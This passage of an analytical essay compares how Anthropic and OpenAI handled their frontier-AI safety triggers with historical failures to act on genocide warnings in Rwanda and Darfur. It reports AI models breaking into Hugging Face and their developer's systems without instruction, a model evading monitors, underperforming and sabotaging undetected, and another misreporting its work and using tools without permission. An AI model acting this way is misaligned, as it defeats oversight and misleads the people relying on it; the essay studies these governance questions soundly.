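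Anthropic deserves credit for declaring on the basis of a forecast. A company looking for excuses could have waited for measurements, which would have arrived after the acceleration. But two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the newsroom or on the policy page, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or the speed-up Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic may also have had less incentive to stay silent in a prospectus, because a company can be sued for leaving out something important.

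The declaration required much less of Anthropic than someone in 2023 would have expected. At this threshold, the policy calls for Anthropic to complete ambitious security projects, log and monitor all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, get better than its outside testers at finding jailbreaks, and publish the results. Some of this was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met a jailbreak goal in October, almost three months early, so a non-binding goal did get results. It met the goal with an automated system, which it compared with paid outside jailbreak hunters in tests on its biological-weapons classifiers. But none of these measures requires a pause, and the promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a *model* past the threshold. The filing leaves open whether that condition is met.

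### A resignation and a six-week delay

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, but judged current models low-risk. The dispute was over what a company that believes in the danger should do, and hardly anyone involved denied the danger itself.

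The RSP does not say that such a warning must trigger a response. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. But an employee who thinks Anthropic is following the policy, and that the policy is too weak, has no breach to report.

Anthropic gave its fullest public answer to such critics on 30 November, when its chief executive announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. It was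 also prepared to extend the delay in January.

No trigger required this delay either, at least by Amodei's account. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports him saying that the delay was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. But it came less than three weeks after the filing and had similar aims to the policy's plan for the threshold, so the declaration may have contributed to it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right about the race, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that its written promise to delay requires.

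Anthropic did delay its next model, but smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to build superintelligence.

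Investors didn't seem to mind. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is poor evidence, especially after a weekend of unconfirmed rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, but it counts a little against the assumption that shareholders will punish any delay.

In the same essay, Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This commitment is broader than the pledge the company dropped, and there is no reason to think it insincere. But it sets no threshold, test or deadline, and it would take effect only if Amodei, who runs the company, changed his mind.

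### What one company's record can settle

ASL-3 is a counterexample to the claim that a voluntary trigger can't work when the evidence is uncertain, and Mythos Preview is a counterexample to the claim that companies never hold back without one. Explaining why Anthropic kept one promise and withdrew another is much harder, because several things changed together. The ASL-3 safeguards were affordable, nearly ready and within one company's power, and the later ones were none of these. Any of these differences might have been decisive. The company's character may also matter. Its founders built its reputation on safety, and it might have abandoned the promise sooner if they hadn't.

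Anthropic also publishes redlines, changelogs and accounts of its own lapses, so its retreats are easier to find than those of a company that publishes little. Comparing developers by the number of known failures would penalise the more open ones. Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have paused under the old RSP, because it withdrew the pledge before declaring any model dangerous enough to test it.

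## Case report: OpenAI and its "Critical" cyber threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI still had a pledge like the one Anthropic had dropped. It paused part of the work on Astra, added safeguards, and released the model 27 days after announcing the warning. Whether it kept its pledge depends largely on one sentence it had written sixteen months earlier.

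### What OpenAI had promised

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that such a model could let one person cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems.

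If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". In April 2025 the framework contained no such standard. Its appendix describes safeguards only for High models and labels them illustrative. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice even for High models.

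The word "specified" makes the halt much weaker than it sounds, because a developer can end it by writing a standard without meeting it. If Heron's developer had made the same promise and got its test results on a Monday, it could have written a standard that night and resumed development on Tuesday without building any of the new safeguards.

Other parts of the framework close some of this gap. A Critical model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. So OpenAI had to write a standard before resuming work and protect the model during that work. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints. The board can reverse that decision.

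OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. That would have been a good time to publish the missing standard, since no launch would have depended on it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

The first public argument over this wording came in February 2026 and concerned the lower threshold, High. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for hacking. But the model passed all three of OpenAI's early-warning tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, while its predecessor completed 8. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached High, so it treated the model as High.

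This triggered protections against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, had other models monitor conversations, and made frequent users of the riskiest features verify their identity. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitoring system and found six tricks that worked on every sample request, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the six were no reason to delay the launch, because it had other layers of protection. That decision may have been right, but the framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and the system card gives none for tricks like these, so a reader can't tell how many would have been unacceptable.

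The public dispute was about a different protection, the framework's safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of launching without these required safeguards. The group and OpenAI were relying on different columns of the same table. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and argued that the safeguards apply only if a model combines High hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to operate independently over extended periods.

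| Associated risk | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's technical controls could compromise its ability to track and limit every other risk | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" |

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule. If a model skilled at hacking is dangerous inside the company only when it can also act alone for long periods, there is little point in guarding against one that can't. Another table in the framework, which lists potential responses to abilities OpenAI is still studying, gives this reading some support. The potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical for one of the three main dangers.

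The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though. The column that sets out the duties includes conditions such as "large-scale" but none about autonomy, which OpenAI could have added. An appendix is stronger evidence against OpenAI's position. It lists several ways to show that safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and one is to show, with tests of long-range autonomy, that the model can't act autonomously. That option would be pointless if the duty applied only to autonomous models. On this reading, OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it had to demonstrate it.

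OpenAI couldn't be very confident about the model's long-range autonomy because, as it acknowledged in the system card, it had no robust tests for this and had to use proxies. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxies and the judgement of internal experts showed no such ability. Yet the same system card describes the model's performance in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI therefore treated its doubt about autonomy as a reason not to add safeguards, even though it had added them because of doubt about hacking.

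OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, and it saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity to misbehave. But the monitoring worked after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework describes.

OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule all along. This is still reinterpretation, because the public had only the wording to go on until OpenAI explained what it meant in the document that accompanied the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, complained that OpenAI was calling the rule ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". The timing of the clarification matters more than OpenAI's openness about it, because if OpenAI had published it a month earlier, critics could have objected to the weaker rule but not accused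 OpenAI of breaking the old one.

The complaint had potential legal force because California had just begun requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the Midas Project was still making the same argument in July.

OpenAI now designates a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the purposes of that law. The framework has three tiers for hacking, and the top one repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but the tier table lists no halt for it. OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law.

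### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, the argument over autonomy gained a real example when two OpenAI models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The company was running both with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

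Several safety advocates thought this met the Critical threshold. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying that it would on a plain reading of the framework, since the unreleased model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and, if not, whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before going further.

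OpenAI didn't answer that. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, under the oversight of the board's safety committee, and would publish a technical report.

The critics' case is good but not conclusive. Johnston himself pointed out that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face included the most severe kind. The threshold also refers to "many" critical systems, and the incident involved only one company's. The incident better fits the other way of reaching Critical, because the models apparently carried out a whole attack in pursuit of the general goal of doing well on a test. Someone would still have to decide whether Hugging Face counted as a "hardened" target and whether the strategy was new.

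But in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without conclusive evidence, because it couldn't rule that level out. Applying the same standard to the July break-in would probably have meant treating the unreleased model as Critical. OpenAI apparently never did, since it later described Astra, which took no part in the incident, as the first model it had designated Critical.

OpenAI did act, however. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. A company can easily make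 this mistake if it ranks risks by what it thinks its models can do, because the abilities it underestimates will show up in work it isn't monitoring.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI responded that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI disbanded the group responsible for assessing catastrophic risks shortly before the company's most important assessment.

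### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI announced the warning about Astra on 7 August, the day after reaching its conclusion. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company explained that, based on the latest tests and expert views, it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights. Work that already met the controls could continue.

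Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Both descriptions are fair, but they describe slowing development, not halting it.

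On 18 August, OpenAI added that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

The post presented these steps as a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra, so a reader could easily take the two-week pause as the promised halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, ties the pause more specifically to the incident. The pause applied to some of Astra's training, but neither post gives its dates. The pause is weak evidence of what the Critical trigger achieved, because OpenAI might have paused for the same two weeks if Astra had never come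 near the threshold.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems either. OpenAI deserves credit for not insisting on the narrowest reading of the threshold, but that makes the lack of a designation in July harder to defend.

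In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the largest training run on 28 August. Astra went on sale on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, initially to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking features, and defenders were to get wider access later.

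| What OpenAI had written | What it did | Did it keep to this? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and monitoring on 7 August, before confirming Critical | Yes |
| Halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls, and let other work continue | Only if the new controls count as the standard |
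| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Isolated risky work, monitored Astra whenever it used tools, held its largest run until 28 August | Largely, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Strengthened refusals and monitoring, restricted advanced hacking features | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a revision on 18 August, released Astra under the old text | No |

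### What the safeguards cost and how well they work

The new monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it watches, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If running those models cost $1 billion, watching them would cost about $200 million more. (The 20 percent applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, not to its whole computing bill.)

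Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

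That is a better if-then commitment than the one in the framework. It has a deadline, it assigns the decision to particular teams, and work stops if they remain unsure. It is also much easier to follow, because a false alarm interrupts one task rather than a whole model, so OpenAI can be strict without risking a launch each time.

Astra also appears safer than its predecessor in most respects. It refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests in tests where the attacker tried to defeat its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

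The main weakness is in the monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, disclosed that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI stresses that it found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security rules on its own. Both points are reassuring about ordinary use, but the monitoring is meant for cases where the model's alignment fails, and Astra's good behaviour elsewhere wouldn't help much then.

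OpenAI reported this openly on launch day. Doing so didn't contradict the decision to release, because the framework doesn't set a level of evasion at which monitoring stops being sufficient.

### The revision that has yet to appear

OpenAI announced in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023, now that models are approaching or reaching the thresholds described in it. In February, the company had already promised to clarify in future versions what it meant about long-range autonomy.

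In early December 2026, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest. On 18 November, OpenAI had published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post about its safeguards from research through to release. The post is useful as a description of current practice, but OpenAI can change its practice without breaking a promise. The April 2025 text therefore still leaves the February dispute open, and OpenAI apparently still has no published standard for Critical models, although it now sells such a model.

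The delay has some justification. OpenAI learned a lot about monitoring and isolation over the summer, and a rushed standard might have been a bad one. But pressure to weaken the standard could grow with each new Critical model, because a strict one might then apply to something customers already use.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Shelving it meant giving up a model that was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help.

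In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave in an interview. The model had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for deception. It counts deception as evidence that a model is misaligned, but doesn't set a level at which OpenAI must cancel a release. OpenAI's leaders therefore held back a valuable model on their own judgement, as Anthropic's did when they restricted Mythos Preview. In one respect OpenAI went further than it had with Astra, by cancelling the release rather than delaying it.

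The comparison also suggests that cost affected OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 and keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on safer successors. An unreliable model is also bad for business, because customers don't want software that lies about its work. Astra's hacking ability was dangerous, but some customers would pay for it, so the company had a stronger reason to look for a way to release the model safely.

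### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

A defender of OpenAI can point out that it acted while still unsure and told the public within a day. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings at the time, and Anthropic had just insisted that it had no need to slow down. The race argument predicts that a company in this situation will look for a way out of its commitments.

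OpenAI had an escape clause about competitors that might have allowed it to lower its safeguards. To use it, OpenAI would have had to judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than those of the less careful competitor. OpenAI didn't rely on this clause in either of its September posts.

Pausing only the unprotected work was also arguably better than a complete halt. The danger during development comes from running a powerful model in systems that can't contain it. Work in secure systems is much less dangerous, and some of it was needed to make Astra safe. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, and a complete halt would have stopped that work too.

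The case against OpenAI starts with its own wording, "halt further development", which made no exception for work that met new controls. OpenAI complied only if those controls were the missing Critical standard. Its posts don't identify them as that standard, and they describe kinds of protection without giving the level most of them must reach. OpenAI also wrote the requirements after the Hugging Face incident, with a launch approaching, and then judged for itself that it had met them. It released the model two days after confirming the model was Critical.

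The pauses that attracted the most attention were also less connected to the trigger than they seemed. OpenAI links the two-week pause to Hugging Face. The largest training run, which it held back until 28 August, was for future versions of Astra, so the hold may not have delayed the September launch at all. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but doesn't say by how much.

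The warning produced a substantial response, but probably little of it was due to the halt clause. OpenAI can argue that it obeyed the clause literally, because the clause allows development to resume as soon as somebody specifies a standard. The main fault was in the drafting, which left that standard, the most important part of the promise, undefined until it was needed. February is a clearer case of reinterpretation, because OpenAI had to add a condition that wasn't in the list of duties.

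If OpenAI had published its Critical standard on 7 August, including the level required of each safeguard, outsiders could have compared it with the disclosures of 3 September and asked, for example, whether a monitor that Astra can sometimes evade was good enough. OpenAI can still publish a standard for later models, and it would at least predate the launch plan for the next one.

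## Historical cases: warnings of genocide that went unanswered

In January 1994, UN officials also had to interpret a loosely worded text, the mandate of their peacekeepers in Rwanda. The peacekeepers' commander had warned of a plan to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority, and he wanted to seize some of the weapons. The officials decided that the mandate didn't allow it. Three months later, extremists from the Hutu majority began a genocide that killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days.

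Investigators have since studied this failure, and several like it, far more closely than anyone has studied an AI company. They have had cables, secret memos and court testimony to work from, so they can often see at which step a warning stopped.

### The cable of 11 January

UN peacekeepers were in Rwanda to supervise a peace agreement between the Hutu-led government and a mainly Tutsi rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. Their commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant who trained a militia called the Interahamwe. The informant said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected the purpose was to kill them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes, and that the militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. He offered to show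 the UN a store of at least 135 weapons in return for protection. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only about protecting the informant.

According to an independent inquiry led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson (United Nations, 1999), headquarters forbade the raid and stressed the need to avoid anything "that might lead to the use of force". Headquarters told Dallaire to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and to assume that the president knew nothing about it, although the militia belonged to his party. Habyarimana promised to investigate and never reported back. The party's chairman seemed unnerved, and reportedly ordered his people to hand out the weapons faster.

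The argument over the raid was about the wording of the UN force's mandate. Under the peace agreement, an international force was to help recover illegal weapons. The Security Council, partly at the urging of the United States, reduced this to helping secure Kigali within a weapons-free area "established by the parties". Dallaire thought he could still seize weapons there, but headquarters thought this was up to the Rwandans.

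The United Nations inquiry concluded that if the mandate ruled out the obvious response to a planned massacre, officials at headquarters should have told the Council, which could have changed it. The inquiry found no evidence that they did. It faulted them for this but not for their narrow reading of the mandate, because the Council had weakened the text on purpose. A useful test of any narrow reading of a rule is whether the officials who made it went to someone who could change the rule, as they would if they regretted that it forbade action.

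Dallaire had also drafted something close to an if-then commitment. The draft rules of engagement he sent to New York in November 1993 covered ethnically or politically motivated crimes such as executions and attacks on refugees. If these occurred, they would "morally and legally require" the mission to use all available means to stop them. Headquarters never formally answered. The inquiry thought Dallaire could reasonably treat the rules as approved, but another senior member of the mission said he had ignored them because they didn't match reality. When the killing began, the mission didn't follow this rule. Dallaire and others blamed a lack of resources and problems of command, and some units did have only a day or two of drinking water. The rules for the force that later replaced the mission omitted this one.

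### How clear the warning was

PBS Frontline's *The Warning That Was Ignored* states that everything the informant told Dallaire came true three months later. The warning looked much less clear at the time. Using evidence from the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, Dobbs (2014) identifies the informant as Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, a former driver whose bosses suspected him of selling the militia's weapons for his own profit. He had exaggerated his importance and falsely claimed to have had commando training. He was also half Tutsi and had a Tutsi wife, so it was odd that the militia would trust him with a plan to exterminate the Tutsi.

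A Belgian intelligence analyst dismissed his information. The French embassy found it plausible but suspected a trick to discredit the president. The tribunal's judges accepted that the army had armed and trained the militia. But even with hindsight, they weren't convinced that it had done so to exterminate the Tutsi, since it was also preparing for a new war with the rebels. In early March, Dallaire himself discounted suggestions that a recent series of killings in Kigali was ethnically motivated.

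So officials in New York had good reasons to hesitate in January, but much of their doubt was easy to resolve. On 12 January, Turatsinze took a peacekeeper into the ruling party's headquarters and showed him about 50 automatic rifles, and the next evening he showed the UN three more stores around the city. This confirmed the part of his story that the UN could check, but the officials in New York didn't change their minds. In early February, after Dallaire and his civilian superior had both asked for permission to act against the weapons, the officials replied that the mission should only monitor.

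This suggests the informant's credibility wasn't the main obstacle. Fighting in Somalia had killed American and Pakistani peacekeepers the year before, and the United States and other powers were pressing the UN to avoid another such disaster. A UN spokesman later said officials thought they had to keep Dallaire "on a leash".

Other warnings never reached the people who needed them. In August 1993, the UN published a report by its own human rights investigator, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, who described massacres of Tutsi and discussed whether the word "genocide" might apply. Dallaire's planning team hadn't heard of the report, and he told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered how many troops to ask for had he known of it. The team estimated that it needed 4,500. Officials in New York expected the Security Council to refuse that many, so the Secretary-General asked for 2,548, and the Council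 never had to turn down the larger number.

### After the killing began

On 6 April, someone shot down Habyarimana's plane. The next day, Rwandan soldiers murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers whom the UN had sent to guard her. Belgium withdrew its troops and lobbied for the whole mission to leave, so the plan Turatsinze had described worked. The extremists wanted the UN to leave, and the UN had unwittingly encouraged them by repeatedly threatening to withdraw if Habyarimana didn't carry out the peace agreement.

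According to *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001), a Pentagon briefing of 11 April predicted "hundreds of thousands of deaths" if the peace process failed. Four days later, the State Department told its diplomats at the UN to oppose any effort to keep the UN mission in Rwanda. Rwanda had a seat on the Security Council, so its interim government, which was organising the genocide, could follow the debate. Ferroggiaro reports that the government, knowing that the UN was in retreat, decided that weekend to extend the killing to the rest of the country.

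On 21 April, the Council cut the force to about 270. It reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops, but member states wouldn't supply the soldiers, and only 550 had arrived by 25 July. By then the rebels had ended the genocide by winning the war.

Ferroggiaro (2004), in *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*, found that mid-level American officials sometimes met twice a day about Rwanda and kept their superiors informed. The National Security Archive's *1994 Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation* (2015) found that high-level attention was minimal and ended once American citizens had left on 11 April. Better intelligence might have changed the UN's response in January, but by late April it would have done little to change Washington's.

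### A word that might commit the government

Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, genocide means killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The states that joined promised to prevent it as well as punish it. American officials therefore worried about what would follow if they used the word. A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May 1994, which Ferroggiaro quotes, advised: "Be Careful." State Department lawyers had worried the day before that a "Genocide finding could commit USG to 'do something'". (USG is the US government.)

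For several weeks, officials looked for alternatives to the word "genocide". Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide* recounts how a Reuters reporter asked a State Department spokesperson how many acts of genocide it takes to make a genocide, and she answered that she wasn't in a position to say. In a statement on 30 April, the Security Council quoted the Genocide Convention's definition almost word for word but did not use the word "genocide".

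By late May 1994, neither the evidence nor the law was stopping US officials from calling the killing in Rwanda genocide. A State Department legal analysis of 16 May found "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred. A memo of 21 May advised Secretary of State Warren Christopher that using the word "genocide" created no legal obligation, and that avoiding it would damage US credibility. Five days later, Alan Kreczko, a White House lawyer, gave the same legal advice in an email in the Clinton Library's *Rwanda II, 1994 [2]* folder, but added that a finding of genocide would increase "political pressure to do something". Christopher publicly called the killing genocide on 10 June, when most of the victims were already dead.

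US officials remained reluctant to use the word "genocide" for weeks after their lawyers had told them that doing so would create no legal duty. People often cite the May discussion paper as proof that the United States avoided the word to escape such a duty, but the later documents suggest that this was not the only reason. Officials also had to consider what the public would expect. People may therefore be reluctant to declare that a trigger has been met even if no written response is attached to it.

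American peacekeeping policy made inaction even easier. A presidential directive of 3 May listed conditions that a peace operation had to meet before the United States would take part, which put the burden of proof on officials who wanted to help.

### Darfur: the word without the response

Ten years later, the United States did use the word "genocide", about attacks by Sudan's government and an allied militia, the Janjaweed, on non-Arab communities in the western region of Darfur. In July 2004, the State Department sent a team to refugee camps in neighbouring Chad, where it interviewed 1,136 people. The interviews showed a consistent and widespread pattern of atrocities, according to the testimony excerpted in JURIST's *The Crisis in Darfur* (2004). On 9 September, Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate committee that "genocide has been committed in Darfur". According to the United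 States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *United States Declares Genocide in Darfur*, this was the first time an American government had called an ongoing crisis genocide.

Powell then told the senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination". According to Arab News, he argued that the United States was already doing everything it could to make Sudan's government act responsibly, and that people in Darfur needed help whatever anyone called the violence. He had a point. FindLaw explained at the time that the United States was pressing the Security Council to threaten Sudan's oil exports, but the Council was deeply split and no other country had adopted the finding of genocide.

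Critics doubted that the US government had done all it could. *Secretary of State Colin Powell's Genocide Determination* (2004) objects that Powell treated a referral to the UN, which the United States had already planned, as enough to meet the country's duty to prevent genocide. One critic quoted by IPS wanted a multinational force sent immediately. John Prendergast of the International Crisis Group was more hopeful, but thought the finding would matter only if tougher action at the UN followed.

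Some action did follow, and Powell's finding of genocide may have helped bring it about. The Security Council set up a commission of inquiry, which reported in January 2005 that Sudan's government had no policy of genocide but that the crimes in Darfur might be just as serious. Two months later, the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court. But prosecutions come after the crimes, and they did little for people whose villages the militia had yet to attack.

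U.S. officials avoided declaring that genocide was happening in Rwanda in 1994, which left them free to do nothing. When Powell declared genocide in Darfur in 2004, he kept that freedom by saying that the finding did not require any new action. His approach was more honest, and it put the evidence on the record. But it may also have made the word "genocide" less useful as a warning, because a later government can cite his statement as proof that no new response is necessary.

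### When the duty to prevent begins

The Genocide Convention doesn't specify when the duty to prevent genocide begins or what a state has to do. It allows a state to ask the UN to act, but doesn't require even that. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, filled part of this gap in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's case against Serbia.

The court held that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. Under this rule, the officials who debated whether the killings in Rwanda already met the definition of genocide were asking the wrong question. A duty to prevent genocide is of little use if it begins only after genocide has happened. The rule requires states to act before they have definitive evidence, but not whenever they can't rule genocide out.

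Once the duty begins, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its influence over the likely killers, which is affected by its political ties to them and its distance from the events. It can't excuse inaction by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states together might have succeeded. But it breaches the duty only if genocide then occurs.

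Serbia was an easier case than most because it had armed and financed the Bosnian Serb forces that murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, and it did nothing to restrain them. The court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, but awarded Bosnia no compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia could have stopped the massacre. It is still unclear how much the ruling would require of a distant country with little influence, which is roughly how the United States saw itself in 1994.

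In 2005, governments made a broader promise, called the Responsibility to Protect, to respond collectively and decisively when a state is manifestly failing to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. But they agreed to do so only "on a case-by-case basis", which left them free not to act. Ledbury's *Preventing Mass Atrocities Through Early Warning* contrasts scholars who think the promise changed what states consider acceptable with the political scientist Aidan Hehir, who argues that it is popular with states because it requires so little of them. Governments soon faced another test in Darfur.

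### El Fasher

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed, have been fighting Sudan's army since 2023. They besieged El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, for about 18 months and captured it on 26 October 2025. RSF fighters then killed thousands of people, many from the same non-Arab communities that the Janjaweed attacked twenty years earlier.

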